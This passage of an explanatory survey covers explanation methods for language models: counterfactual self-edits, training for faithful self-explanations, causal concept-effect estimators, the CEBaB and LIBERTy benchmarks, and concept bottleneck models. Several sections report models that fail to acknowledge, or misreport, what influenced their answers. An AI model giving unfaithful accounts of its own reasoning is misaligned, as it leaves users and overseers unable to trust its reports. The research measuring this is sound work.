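The much better results for minimal edits on film reviews are still surprising. Llama 3.3 70B was valid in only 10–25% of cases under Mayne and colleagues' minimal prompt, while Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size, flipped 82–96% of its film review labels. One possible reason is that changing a word is a coarser step than changing a floor area. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" moves a review a long way towards "positive", whereas a house can shrink by 500 square feet at a time. The instructions also differed. Mayne and colleagues asked for an edit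 that fell *just* across the boundary, which encourages a model to leave little margin for error.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model first list the words responsible for its answer and then change as few of them as possible. Of the three prompts, this one kept the text closest to the original in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Its edits also fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence more often than the other prompts' edits did, again in 15 of the 20. The researchers conclude that asking for a rationale makes the explanations look more human but less faithful. Their flip rates only partly support the claim about faithfulness. The rationale prompt had a higher flip rate than the plain prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations, but for Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters, it flipped fewer answers than either of the other prompts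 on both tasks.

Specialised questions can be much harder. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi gave six models 150 medical exam questions and asked for the smallest realistic change to each case that would make a specified different answer correct. Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25%) succeeded. One model succeeded by doubling a patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of heparin. Another attempt failed because the model changed the patient's sex and then gave the same answer. The best model, MedGemma 27B, succeeded 63% of the time, although it answered 87% of the original questions correctly.

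These figures are not directly comparable with the others. A change counted only if an automated judge, usually GPT-4o mini, also found it plausible, and no clinician checked the judge's decisions. The models needed medical knowledge to work out what would make another answer correct, so a failure does not necessarily mean that a model misjudged its own decision boundary.

### Training models to explain themselves

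Mayne and colleagues suggest that models predict their own behaviour poorly because ordinary training never rewards self-prediction. Models learn to predict text about the world, and later to give good answers, but not to predict how they would answer in a separate conversation. Rewarding this is difficult because the correct explanation depends on how the particular model behaves. Human annotators cannot write it in advance, so the training signal has to come from running the model. *Self-CTRL*, for example, bases its training objective on agreement between a model's description of its behaviour in one context and its actual behaviour in another.

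In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) blanked out one word at a time in each text to find the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer. They used that word to build explanations in three styles. For the text "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the first style names the word "hate", the second repeats the sentence with that word blanked out, and the third gives a counterfactual, "I love waking up early". They then trained two versions of the model Tulu-2 on explanations like these.

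In the larger version, with 13 billion parameters, the share of valid one-word counterfactuals rose from 30% to 60% on the sentiment of tweets and from 5% to 42% on news topics, but fell from 24% to 19% on the logical relation between two sentences. These figures exclude replies that broke the format rules, such as those that changed more than one word. Every valid counterfactual in this test is also minimal in the number of words changed, since no edit can change fewer than one. The one-word limit probably lowers the scores, because in some texts no single replacement is enough to change the model's answer.

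The training carried over to other styles of explanation. After learning only to name the decisive word in tweets, the larger model also wrote valid counterfactuals about tweets more often, even though naming requires a word that supports the answer, while a counterfactual has to contradict it. Transfer to new tasks was less reliable, and only naming improved consistently. Training on tweets improved naming by 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on news topics. Doi and colleagues considered whether the model had learned a trick that suited the test. It was not repeating a fixed list, since it named words like "hate" and "not" in tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" in news stories.

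In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models to write free-text explanations that mention a factor only if it affected the answer. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". The explanation should mention this word if, and only if, it changes the model's answer, for example to say that Jordan wanted to take credit. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and rewarded explanations that followed this rule. After training on inserted words, the correlation between whether a word affected the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B.

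The researchers also trained the same models to answer only yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between these replies and the truth reached 0.54 and 0.55, yet the models still tended to omit the influential words from their explanations. Detecting an influence and reporting it unprompted therefore seem to be separate skills.

Learning to report the influence of inserted words did little to help the models report other kinds of influence. When the insertion was a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the Llama model trained on random words reached a correlation of only 0.18, and the Qwen model showed no transfer. Cheah and colleagues add that they determined just once, before training, which insertions were influential. Some of the gain may therefore come from the models' answers drifting towards the old labels. *A Positive Case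 for Faithfulness* raises the broader objection that tests varying one concept at a time cannot show whether explanations capture how several factors combine.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) directly trained models to predict their own behaviour. An investigator model looked for odd behaviour in replies to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Each experiment yields a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change the model's behaviour.

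Training on these questions improved predictions about new cases, prompts from a different source, and the effect of removing planted hints. Training on open-ended explanations gave weaker and more mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt instead of asking the model about it. A model that can predict the effect of a proposed edit still has to come up with good edits before it can write a minimal counterfactual.

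### Tests on frontier models in 2026

The newest models in Mayne and colleagues' study date from April 2025. No published test appears to have measured validity and minimality together on 2026 frontier models.

The nearest equivalent is a test in *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026), which covers eleven frontier models, including GPT-5.5. A user asks a question and suggests an answer, and the model must end its reply by stating whether it relied on the suggestion. The researchers then ask the question four more times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer in at most one of the four reruns. They count it as not influential if the model rejected it or gave the suggested answer in at least three reruns.

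Nine of the eleven models acknowledged only 1–31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55%, but it also reported being influenced by 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. The average of each model's accuracy on influential suggestions and its accuracy on non-influential ones was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing would score 0.50.

This test requires less of a model than writing a counterfactual does, because the experimenters have already chosen the change. But the low scores may partly reflect a habit of not mentioning influences. Zhou and colleagues took replies from four smaller open models, rewrote only the final statement in each reply to match the measured influence, and trained each model on its own edited replies. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86, higher than any of the frontier models, which had not been trained this way.

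A model that learned to acknowledge influences in its reasoning scored 0.74 there, but only 0.50, which is chance, in the final answer that users read. A rerun of Cheah and colleagues' reward also left final answers at chance, though it omitted parts of their set-up. Training on user suggestions alone made models worse at acknowledging other sources of influence. Training on four kinds together (user suggestions, retrieved passages, the output of software tools and another AI's answers) improved acknowledgement of all four, and the improvement partly carried over to kinds not in the training data.

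## Measuring how much a concept affects the answer

Measuring how much a degree matters to the screening model requires changing only the degree in an application and recording how much the model's output changes, even if the decision stays the same.

A concept is not tied to any one word. A CV can show that an applicant has a degree without using the word "degree", and the word can appear in another sense ("a high degree of independence") or where the applicant has no degree ("left without a degree"). Importance scores for single words would split the influence of education across all the places where the CV hints at it. Calderon and Reichart describe concepts as an abstraction of the input, which avoids having to explain a long, complex raw text.

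A concept can have more than two values. A restaurant review may praise the food, criticise it or not mention it, so "the effect of the food" is defined only for a change from one value to another, such as from praise to criticism.

### Setting a concept versus observing it

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the average effect of a concept for image classifiers, and researchers who study text have adopted their definition. Let C be the concept and f(X) the model's output for a text X. The average causal concept effect of changing C from c to c′ is

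CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)].

E[…] is the average over all the texts that could arise. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, and do(C = c′) means setting the concept C to c′ in every text, whatever its value was before. The ordinary condition C = c′ selects only the texts that already have this value.

Suppose twelve people apply to the employer from the earlier example, whose model accepts anyone with years + 3 × degree ≥ 6. Six have no degree and between 1 and 6 years of experience. The other six are graduates with between 3 and 8 years. The model accepts all the graduates but only one of the others, a difference of 5/6. However, it would accept ten of the twelve if they all had degrees and four if none did, so the CaCE of a degree is only (10 − 4)/12 = 1/2. The rest of the difference arises because the graduates also have more experience.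 They may be older and have had time for both. Age would then be a confounder, a common cause of the concept and of something else that affects the answer.

For a single text x, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, used an individual version:

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x).

u stands for all the other circumstances in which someone wrote x. The formula keeps them fixed, changes the concept, and compares the model's output for the resulting text with its output for x. If we write acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, a degree has an individual effect of 1 for an applicant with four years of experience and 0 for an applicant with one year.

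### A degree that costs two years of work

So far a degree has left experience unchanged. In reality, someone who spends time at university may start work later. The next table shows the six applicants without a degree, first as they are, then with a degree and the same experience, and finally with a degree and two years' less experience. (The applicant with one year would have none left.)

| Years of experience now | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
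|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Degree, same years | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Degree, two years fewer | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |

If years are held fixed, adding a degree changes three of the five rejections to acceptances, so the average effect over the six applicants is 3/6. If the degree also reduces an applicant's years by two, only the applicant with five years changes from rejected to accepted, and the average effect is 1/6.

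Experience is a mediator here because the degree changes it and it changes the answer. The effect of 3/6 is the direct effect, which leaves out influence that passes through mediators. The effect of 1/6 is the total effect, which includes it. An applicant who wonders whether she should have gone to university needs the total effect, because she could not have studied and worked full-time in the same years. Somebody who wants to know whether the model itself rewards degrees needs the direct effect.

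The choice matters most for concepts such as gender. A screening model might treat identical CVs the same regardless of gender but still accept fewer women, because the women in its applicant pool had more career interruptions. Gender would then have a total effect but no direct effect. Researchers cannot tell from the model alone which concepts are mediators, so someone has to supply a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each concept to the concepts it influences. This graph is a set of assumptions about applicants' lives.

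### Estimating an effect by rewriting the text

Four families of methods estimate concept effects for a finished model, unlike concept bottlenecks, which developers have to build in. The most literal approach is to write the missing text. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, have a large language model do this:

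1. A researcher uses the causal graph to list the confounders and the mediators of the concept.
2. The language model receives the original text with an instruction to change the concept from c to c′ and keep the confounders as they are. To estimate a total effect, the researcher lets the mediators change. To estimate a direct effect, the researcher adds them to the list of things to keep.
3. The explained model processes both versions, and the difference between its outputs is the estimated ICaCE.
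4. Averaging over many texts gives an estimate of the CaCE.

Unlike iFlip, this procedure does not keep revising the text until the answer flips, because finding that a concept has no effect is a valid result. The explained model is not involved in the rewriting, so a developer can use one set of rewrites to compare several models. But each concept change in each text needs its own rewrite, which is slow and expensive.

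Gat and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for approximating counterfactuals. They call a method order-faithful if it ranks one concept change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. An order-faithful method can still get the size of every effect wrong. They prove that counterfactual approximations are order-faithful if they give the same average prediction as a real intervention would, but whether a particular language model writes texts that meet this condition has to be tested. They also prove that any method based only on observed data will sometimes get the order wrong, because a small change to the process behind the data, such as a hidden confounder, can reverse the true order without changing the data the method uses.

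### Estimating an effect by matching

Matching replaces the missing text with an existing one. For the applicant with four years of experience and no degree, the ideal match is a graduate with four years who resembles her in every other relevant way. The procedure is:

1. Collect texts in which the concept has the new value c′.
2. Rank them by similarity to the original text.
3. Take the closest few, usually three in recent work, and average the explained model's outputs for them.
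4. Subtract the model's output for the original text.

Gat and colleagues found that matching was up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting, and that averaging over several matches improved every method they tested. But good matches are hard to find. In one job application dataset described below, eight concepts can combine in 3,456 ways, while the researchers set aside only 500 texts for the explanation methods.

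The results depend heavily on how the method measures similarity. One option is to compare concept values. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested a version called Approx, which uses trained classifiers to predict each text's concept values. It then looks for a text that matches on every concept other than the one being studied, allowing one mismatch if there is no perfect match. Their own variant, ConVecs, compares the classifiers' probabilities for all the concepts, so near matches get partial credit.

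The alternative is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to summarize a whole text. Two CVs may have similar general-purpose embeddings because both mention marketing, even if one candidate is far better qualified. Fine-tuned matching reduces this problem by first training the embedding model to predict the outcome, such as how good an applicant is. Texts that are alike in ways that matter for the outcome then have similar embeddings.

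### Erasing a concept from the activations

Concept erasure changes the model's activations and leaves the text alone. LEACE, a method from 2023, works as follows:

1. A researcher runs the model on texts with known concept values and records the activations.
2. LEACE uses them to compute a transformation after which no weighted sum of the activations predicts the concept any better than guessing. Of all the transformations that achieve this, it picks the one that disturbs the activations least.
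3. The researcher applies the transformation while the model processes a new text, and compares the output with the normal one.

Erasure requires access to the activations, so it cannot be used on models that users can only reach over the internet. It also removes a concept without replacing it with another value. This makes sense for a symptom such as fever, which a patient may not have. But removing gender from the activations does not give an applicant a different gender, so erasure cannot estimate the effect of changing a woman's CV into a man's.

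The effects of correlated concepts are also hard to separate. If patients with a fever usually feel weak too, activations that help predict fever will also carry information about weakness. Erasing fever may remove some of this information, so the change in the output would partly reflect the effect of weakness.

### Concept vectors and Shapley scores

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, looks at how sensitive the model's output is to small movements of its activations in the direction of a concept:

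1. A researcher records the activations for texts with the concept and texts without it.
2. A simple classifier learns to separate the two groups with a flat boundary. The direction at right angles to this boundary is the concept vector, v.
3. For each possible answer k, the researcher takes the gradient of the model's score f with respect to the activations a and multiplies it by the concept vector: ∇fₖ(a) · v.

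A positive result means that a small step towards the concept would raise the score for answer k. The gradient is supposed to show whether the model uses the concept, which the classifier alone cannot do.

Goyal and colleagues showed how this can go wrong with pictures of coloured bars. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. With enough data the network learned to ignore colour, and its answer stayed the same when the experimenters recoloured a bar. The true effect of colour was therefore zero, but TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible. When the colours were equally common in both groups, TCAV correctly gave a score of zero. The error probably came from the correlation in the data, since a classifier trained to find green bars can succeed by finding vertical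 ones.

ConceptSHAP uses concept vectors to divide credit among several concepts. It applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For every subset of the concepts, it estimates how well those concepts alone can reproduce the model's performance. A concept's score is the average change in this estimate when that concept is added, taken over all orders in which the concepts can be added one by one.

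Suppose accuracy is 50% with no concepts, 70% with education alone, 65% with experience alone and 80% with both. Education adds 20 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 17.5. Experience adds 15 or 10, so its score is 12.5. The two scores add up to the full 30-point gain. But they measure shares of predictive performance, not changes in the output after an intervention, so a concept can have a positive score merely because it is correlated with something the model uses.

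### Restaurant reviews edited by people

To check which estimates are right, researchers need the true effects, and measuring those requires pairs of texts that differ in one concept. Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write such pairs. They started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked for the versions the reviewer would have written if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different and everything else the same. The resulting dataset, CEBaB, contains 15,089 texts, including the edits. Five people checked each edit, and five rated the overall sentiment of each text from one to five stars.

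In a simplified example from the paper, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has a rating of four stars. Changing "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" reduces the rating to two stars, and leaving out the lobster reduces it to three. The model being explained predicts the rating of each version, and the difference between its outputs is the reference effect. An explanation method has to estimate this effect without seeing the edited review. The method's error is the distance between its estimate and the reference effect, averaged over many pairs of reviews.

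The researchers originally tested TCAV, ConceptSHAP, an earlier erasure method called INLP and several others. Most could not beat a simple baseline, the Approx form of matching, which uses a different review with the desired combination of ratings as the counterfactual.

A year later, Gat and colleagues used CEBaB again to compare explanations of five models across 24 concept changes (four aspects, each with six changes between positive, negative and unmentioned). Rewriting the text with a language model gave the best explanations. They found similar results on a second dataset they built, which covers people's stances towards topics such as abortion and uses reference counterfactuals written by GPT-4.

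### Texts from a known causal process

Human edits are only approximations. A crowdworker who edits a restaurant review to describe worse food has to guess what else the diner would have changed. To get references that do not depend on such guesses, Toker and colleagues defined the process that generates the texts in their LIBERTy benchmark. An equation determines each concept's value from the concepts that influence it and random noise. GPT-4o then turns these values into a text of about 300 to 350 words. It also receives an outline and invented personal details, such as hobbies, to make the texts more varied.

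In the three tasks, the explained model has to predict a nurse's risk of workplace violence from an interview, a patient's illness from a forum post, or an applicant's quality from a personal statement.

To create a counterfactual, the benchmark's program holds all the noise, the outline and the personal details constant, changes one concept, and recalculates every concept that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes the new text, always using the most probable token, so there is no sampling noise to hold constant.

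In one published example, a male nurse called James works in a psychiatric department. The equation for the department is

department = round(0.5 × male + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise),

where race is a code from 0 to 3, and 1 stands for intensive care and 2 for psychiatry. James is African American, which has the code 0. If his noise is 0.8, for instance, the sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2. For a woman with the same noise it is 1.2, which rounds to 1. The counterfactual nurse is therefore a woman in intensive care. The reference measures a total effect, because the department is a mediator and changes with gender.

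The researchers tested explanations of five models. They trained three smaller ones (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters) on the generated texts, and used Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-4o without further training. They compared eight explanation methods: rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro, five forms of matching, LEACE and ConceptSHAP.

### What the scores mean

Toker and colleagues report two scores for individual effects. The error is the average of three measures of distance between the estimated and the reference effect, and 0 is perfect. The order score, based on order-faithfulness, measures how often an explanation method gets the signs right when it estimates the difference between two effects. Each model outputs three probabilities, so each effect is a list of three changes. Suppose a new level of education changes the probabilities of "weak", "qualified" and "outstanding" by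 −0.4, +0.1 and +0.3, while a change of gender changes them by −0.1, 0 and +0.1. The difference between the two effects is −0.3, +0.1 and +0.2. If a method estimates this difference as −0.2, −0.1 and +0.3, it gets two of the three signs right and scores 0.67.

A random ordering would get about half the signs right, so a method needs to score well above 0.5 to be useful.

| Method | Error, all models | Order, all models | Error, GPT-4o | Order, GPT-4o |
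|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Matching, sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Matching, untuned DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 | – | – |

Fine-tuned matching did best overall, and rewriting ordered the effects no better than chance. LEACE's scores come only from the disease task and the three smaller models, but it still came last when the methods were compared on that task and those models alone. Fine-tuned matching had an average error of 0.29 and an order score of 0.79 there, and rewriting had 0.59 and 0.47. A technical problem may explain LEACE's low scores. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers computed the erasing transformation from the last layer's activations but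 applied it at the embedding layer, where the model first turns words into numbers. If this description is accurate, the experiment was not a fair test of LEACE.

ConceptSHAP scores concepts for a model as a whole, so the researchers compared its ranking of concepts with the ranking by average effect. It put 44% of concept pairs in the right order on the violence task, 33% on the disease task and 45% on job applications, all worse than guessing. Fine-tuned matching ordered 86%, 88% and 78% of pairs correctly on these tasks, respectively.

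How far fine-tuned matching leads depends heavily on the explained model. Its embedding model is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the outcome, and so is one of the explained models. Two such models are likely to represent the same texts as similar. For the explained DeBERTa model, the method had an error of just 0.16 and an order score of 0.88. For GPT-4o, as the table shows, it was only slightly better than matching with off-the-shelf sentence embeddings. For Llama, its average order score was 0.58, not far above chance.

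### Why rewriting won one test and lost the other

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the reference texts were produced. CEBaB's crowdworkers edited short reviews as lightly as they could, and a language model that rewrites a review does much the same. The model scores well because its counterfactuals resemble the human ones, which may only show that it imitates human editors. In LIBERTy, the reference follows from equations that the rewriting model has not been given, so Gemini could not have predicted, for example, that James would work in intensive care if he were female.

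This explanation is plausible for the nurses but fits the disease task badly. In that task, only light sensitivity and nasal congestion influence another symptom, headache. The other symptoms have no mediators to guess, and the rewriting model only has to add, remove or adjust one symptom. If the explanation were right, rewriting should have done best on this task, but it did worst, with an error of 0.67 and an order score of 0.36. The success of Approx also counts against the explanation. Approx uses matches in which all the other concepts agree, including mediators, so it estimates something closer to a direct effect, yet it predicted the total effect better than rewriting did.

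Some of the order scores are also suspiciously low. For Llama on the disease task, rewriting scored 0.10, while guessing would score about 0.5. Ties might be responsible. If Gemini returned the text nearly unchanged for two different symptoms, their estimated effects would be equal, and a difference of zero matches neither a positive nor a negative difference.

The choice of prompt affected the scores somewhat but did not reverse the result. The researchers tried four prompts on job applications and used the one that names both confounders and mediators, which they describe as the best. In their table, it ranked third on both error (0.57) and order (0.54). A prompt that lists all the concepts did better, with 0.54 on error and 0.58 on order. Fine-tuned matching averaged 0.28 and 0.79 for the same task and models.

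Rewriting compared better with the other methods when GPT-4o judged job applications, the case closest to the applicant's. It had the lowest error of any method, 0.43 compared with 0.50 for fine-tuned matching, although matching had the better order score (0.65 against 0.60). The overall averages are therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for a chat model. LIBERTy does show, however, that a method that succeeds on CEBaB may not succeed on longer texts with more complicated causes.

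### Does it matter that GPT-4o wrote the texts?

One objection to LIBERTy is that its texts are synthetic. One generated statement includes the sentence "My medium socioeconomic background has instilled in me a strong work ethic", which few applicants would write. People usually reveal such things indirectly, and an explanation method that works on explicit mentions might fail on hints.

Toker and colleagues reply that an explanation should be faithful to the model rather than to the world, so a good method should correctly estimate how the model behaves even on synthetic text. They also note that language models write a growing share of real text. Their 13 annotators rated the synthetic texts highly for fluency and coherence, found 94% of the intended concept values in them, and gave the pairs 4.4 out of 5 for looking like genuine counterfactuals.

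The reply justifies the reference effects, but not the assumption that results on this benchmark carry over to others. People use a benchmark to choose a method for their own texts, and the ranking of methods could depend on who wrote the texts. Matching may have an advantage here because GPT-4o wrote every candidate text, following the same instructions. Real applicants differ in style as well as in qualifications, so their CVs would be harder to match. Rewriting keeps the original applicant's style, which is less of an advantage when all the texts sound alike.

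GPT-4o also writes each counterfactual from scratch, so it changes details unrelated to the concept. In the pair that contains the sentence about the medium background, only socioeconomic status was supposed to change, but the new statement also mentions leading teams. If mentioning leadership changes the explained model's output, the reference effect of socioeconomic status includes that change. This is correct under the benchmark's rules, because only the concept value changed in GPT-4o's instructions, but most people would not call it an effect of socioeconomic status. A careful rewriter that left the rest of the statement alone would score worse.

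The annotators' results were also weakest for job applications. They found only 85% of the concept values in those statements and rated the pairs 4.1 for plausibility. If a statement omits a concept, the reference cannot properly measure that concept's effect.

### Are large models less sensitive to race and gender?

The same pairs show how strongly each model reacts to each concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the three probabilities, which gives a sensitivity between 0 and 2. They then average this over the texts. They conclude that Llama and GPT-4o react less to demographic concepts than the models trained on the data, and suggest that developers deliberately reduced this sensitivity in the later stages of training. The next table gives their figures for job applications. The last column shows how strongly each concept influences an applicant's actual quality label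 in the benchmark's equations.

| Concept | DeBERTa | GPT-4o | Effect on the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 1.30 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| Work experience | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Certificates | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Age | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

GPT-4o reacted less than DeBERTa to age, race and gender, even though it was instructed to use demographic information, but it also reacted much less to education and certificates. Its sensitivity was 56% of the effect on the true label for gender and 66% for race, compared with 50% for education and 38% for certificates. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o had never seen the benchmark's labels, so it had no basis for reproducing any of these effects.

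The violence task does not support the researchers' suggestion either. GPT-4o had a sensitivity to race of 0.72, the highest of the five models and well above race's effect on the true label, 0.48. Llama's sensitivity was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, from gender to the type of nursing licence, so its low sensitivity was not specific to demographics.

All these figures are total effects. When the benchmark changes a nurse's race, the department may change too, and GPT-4o was very sensitive to the department (1.20). In the job applications, gender influences the true label only through education and what follows from it, such as experience. GPT-4o's sensitivity to gender could therefore come entirely from differences in qualifications. Measuring the direct effect, with education and experience held fixed, would show whether it treats equally qualified men and women differently.

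## Models built to answer through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model scores a text on a list of named concepts, such as "has a degree", and computes its answer from those scores alone. An ordinary language model has no single score for "has a degree", so researchers have to estimate the effect of a degree by comparing texts.

### From text to scores, and from scores to answer

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottlenecks for images in 2020. The design has two parts, which *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) calls the concept encoder and the task predictor. The encoder g turns an input x into concept scores c = g(x), usually between 0 and 1. The predictor f turns the scores into an answer, y = f(c). The predictor is usually a weighted sum, so a person can see how much each concept contributed.

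Suppose the employer builds a model like this to read whole CVs. The encoder extracts the years of experience and a degree score, and the predictor applies the usual rule, years + 3 × degree ≥ 6. An applicant with four years of experience writes that she "read physics at Leeds". The encoder doesn't recognise this as a degree and gives her a degree score of 0, so her total is 4 and the model rejects her. A recruiter checks the scores, spots the mistake, changes the 0 to 1 and reruns the predictor, which now gives a total of 7 and accepts her. This corrects her result, but the encoder will still miss the degree when another applicant describes one in the same way.

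Setting a score by hand also answers a what-if question. If an applicant really has no degree, changing her degree score to 1 gives the direct effect of a degree in one calculation, without rewriting her CV.

Developers need texts labelled with the concepts to train the encoder. They can train the predictor separately on the true concept labels, on the encoder's scores after training the encoder, or together with the encoder.

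Developers can also fit a bottleneck to an existing model, as *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) describes. They freeze the model, learn weighted sums of its activations that serve as concept scores, and train a new predictor on those scores. The concept labels come from a separate dataset or another AI model, which saves a lot of work. However, the new predictor replaces the original model's output layer, so the explanation applies to the combined model and does not explain the original model's decisions.

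### Text classifiers with a concept layer

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, build a text classifier in five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each possible label, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. The four tasks have between 208 and 476 concepts each.
2. An embedding model scores how similar each training text is to each concept.
3. A label-based correction sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different label from the text's own.
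4. A pretrained language model and a new concept layer learn together to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A final layer learns to predict the label from a weighted sum of the scores, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

The next table compares the accuracy of this classifier with that of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

| Task | Ordinary RoBERTa | With concept layer | Concept layer, no label-based correction |
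|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 94.6% | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 98.1% | 93.1% |
| News topics (AG News) | 95.1% | 94.5% | 90.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 99.2% | 99.3% | 98.3% |

The concept layer therefore costs very little accuracy on these tasks, but only with the label-based correction.

Users can also switch off a concept for every text at once. One Yelp customer liked the lobster tails but complained about the price, and the model classed the review as negative. With "overpriced" switched off, "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" had the most influence, and the model classed the review as positive. Switching it off turned 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model found that 2,162 of them (79%) clearly described something as overpriced. The other 564 suggest that the "overpriced" score may reflect something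 besides price, although the checking model may also have missed some complaints.

Many text bottlenecks have a single concept layer near the output, as this one does. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) proposes bottlenecks at several layers instead.

### Writing text through concepts

A few hundred concepts are not enough for a model that writes text, because it also has to produce names, articles and punctuation. Sun and colleagues therefore add a side layer of unnamed numbers alongside the concept layer and compute each token from both. The output layer might then rely on the side layer instead of the concepts. To prevent this, the researchers train a small classifier to detect the concepts in the side layer, and train the side layer to reduce that classifier's accuracy to chance.

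They tested this on Llama3-8B, using each dataset's own labels as the concepts, such as "sport" and "business" for news. They set one concept score to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write, and had another classifier judge whether the text belonged to the chosen category. 85% of the news texts did, compared with 52% when they left out the training against the classifier. With DBpedia's 14 categories, the figures were 76% and 21%. The texts were mostly somewhat less fluent than those of an ordinary fine-tuned Llama. On Yelp reviews, for example, perplexity was 13.0 instead of 6.6. The researchers consider this harmless because incoherent text has a perplexity of around 500.

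Users can steer the topic or sentiment of these models' output by hand. But the models have at most 14 named concepts, and an unnamed side layer has to supply nearly everything else about each word.

### When a score carries more than its name

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose the CV encoder gives graduates a degree score of 0.74 if they live in a wealthy postcode and 0.71 if they live in a poorer one. Either score plainly means "has a degree". Now take two graduates who each have 3.8 years of experience:

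3.8 + 3 × 0.74 = 6.02, so the model accepts;

3.8 + 3 × 0.71 = 5.93, so the model rejects.

Both receive the same explanation, 3.8 years of experience and a degree, with no mention of the postcode. Here the gap of 0.03 has the same effect as only about a month of experience, so it matters only in borderline cases. A predictor trained on these scores could give this gap much more weight. If past hiring favoured the wealthy postcode, a sufficiently flexible predictor could learn to reject every graduate with a score below 0.725.

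Leakage also makes manual corrections harder to interpret. A recruiter who changes 0.71 to 1 erases the leaked information about the postcode along with the encoder's uncertainty about the degree. If the answer changes, she can't tell which of the two was responsible. A score of 1 may also never have occurred in training, so the predictor's response to it could be arbitrary.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove this leak, but it would also hide real uncertainty about ambiguous CVs. Training the predictor on true concept labels keeps it from learning to use the decimals, but a decimal can still change the decision in a borderline case, as the two graduates show.

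The label-based correction in Sun and colleagues' classifier may cause leakage. During training, it sets the target for "overpriced" to zero in every positive review, even one that complains about prices. This rewards the concept layer for basing its "overpriced" score partly on whether the review is negative overall. The researchers attribute the resulting gain in accuracy to better concept labels, but scores that already include the review's overall sentiment would also raise accuracy.

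Crowdworkers' ratings don't rule this out. The workers judged whether the texts with the highest scores for a concept fitted its name. Their average rating was 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for a version of two earlier methods. This suggests that high scores usually mean roughly what they should, but it can't show what distinguishes a score of 0.71 from one of 0.74.

### Does a bottleneck explain by construction?

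The argument for bottlenecks is that their explanations cannot be wrong about the predictor. The predictor receives only the scores, so changing a degree score from 1 to 0 must lower the total by exactly 3. Matching and rewriting can only estimate such an effect.

This is numerically correct, but an applicant receives the explanation in words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a June 2026 report by Guide Labs, which developed a model discussed below, distinguishes the arithmetic from the wording with the example of a score named "sports" that also encodes gender. The arithmetic correctly predicts the effect of changing the score, but the name leaves out gender.

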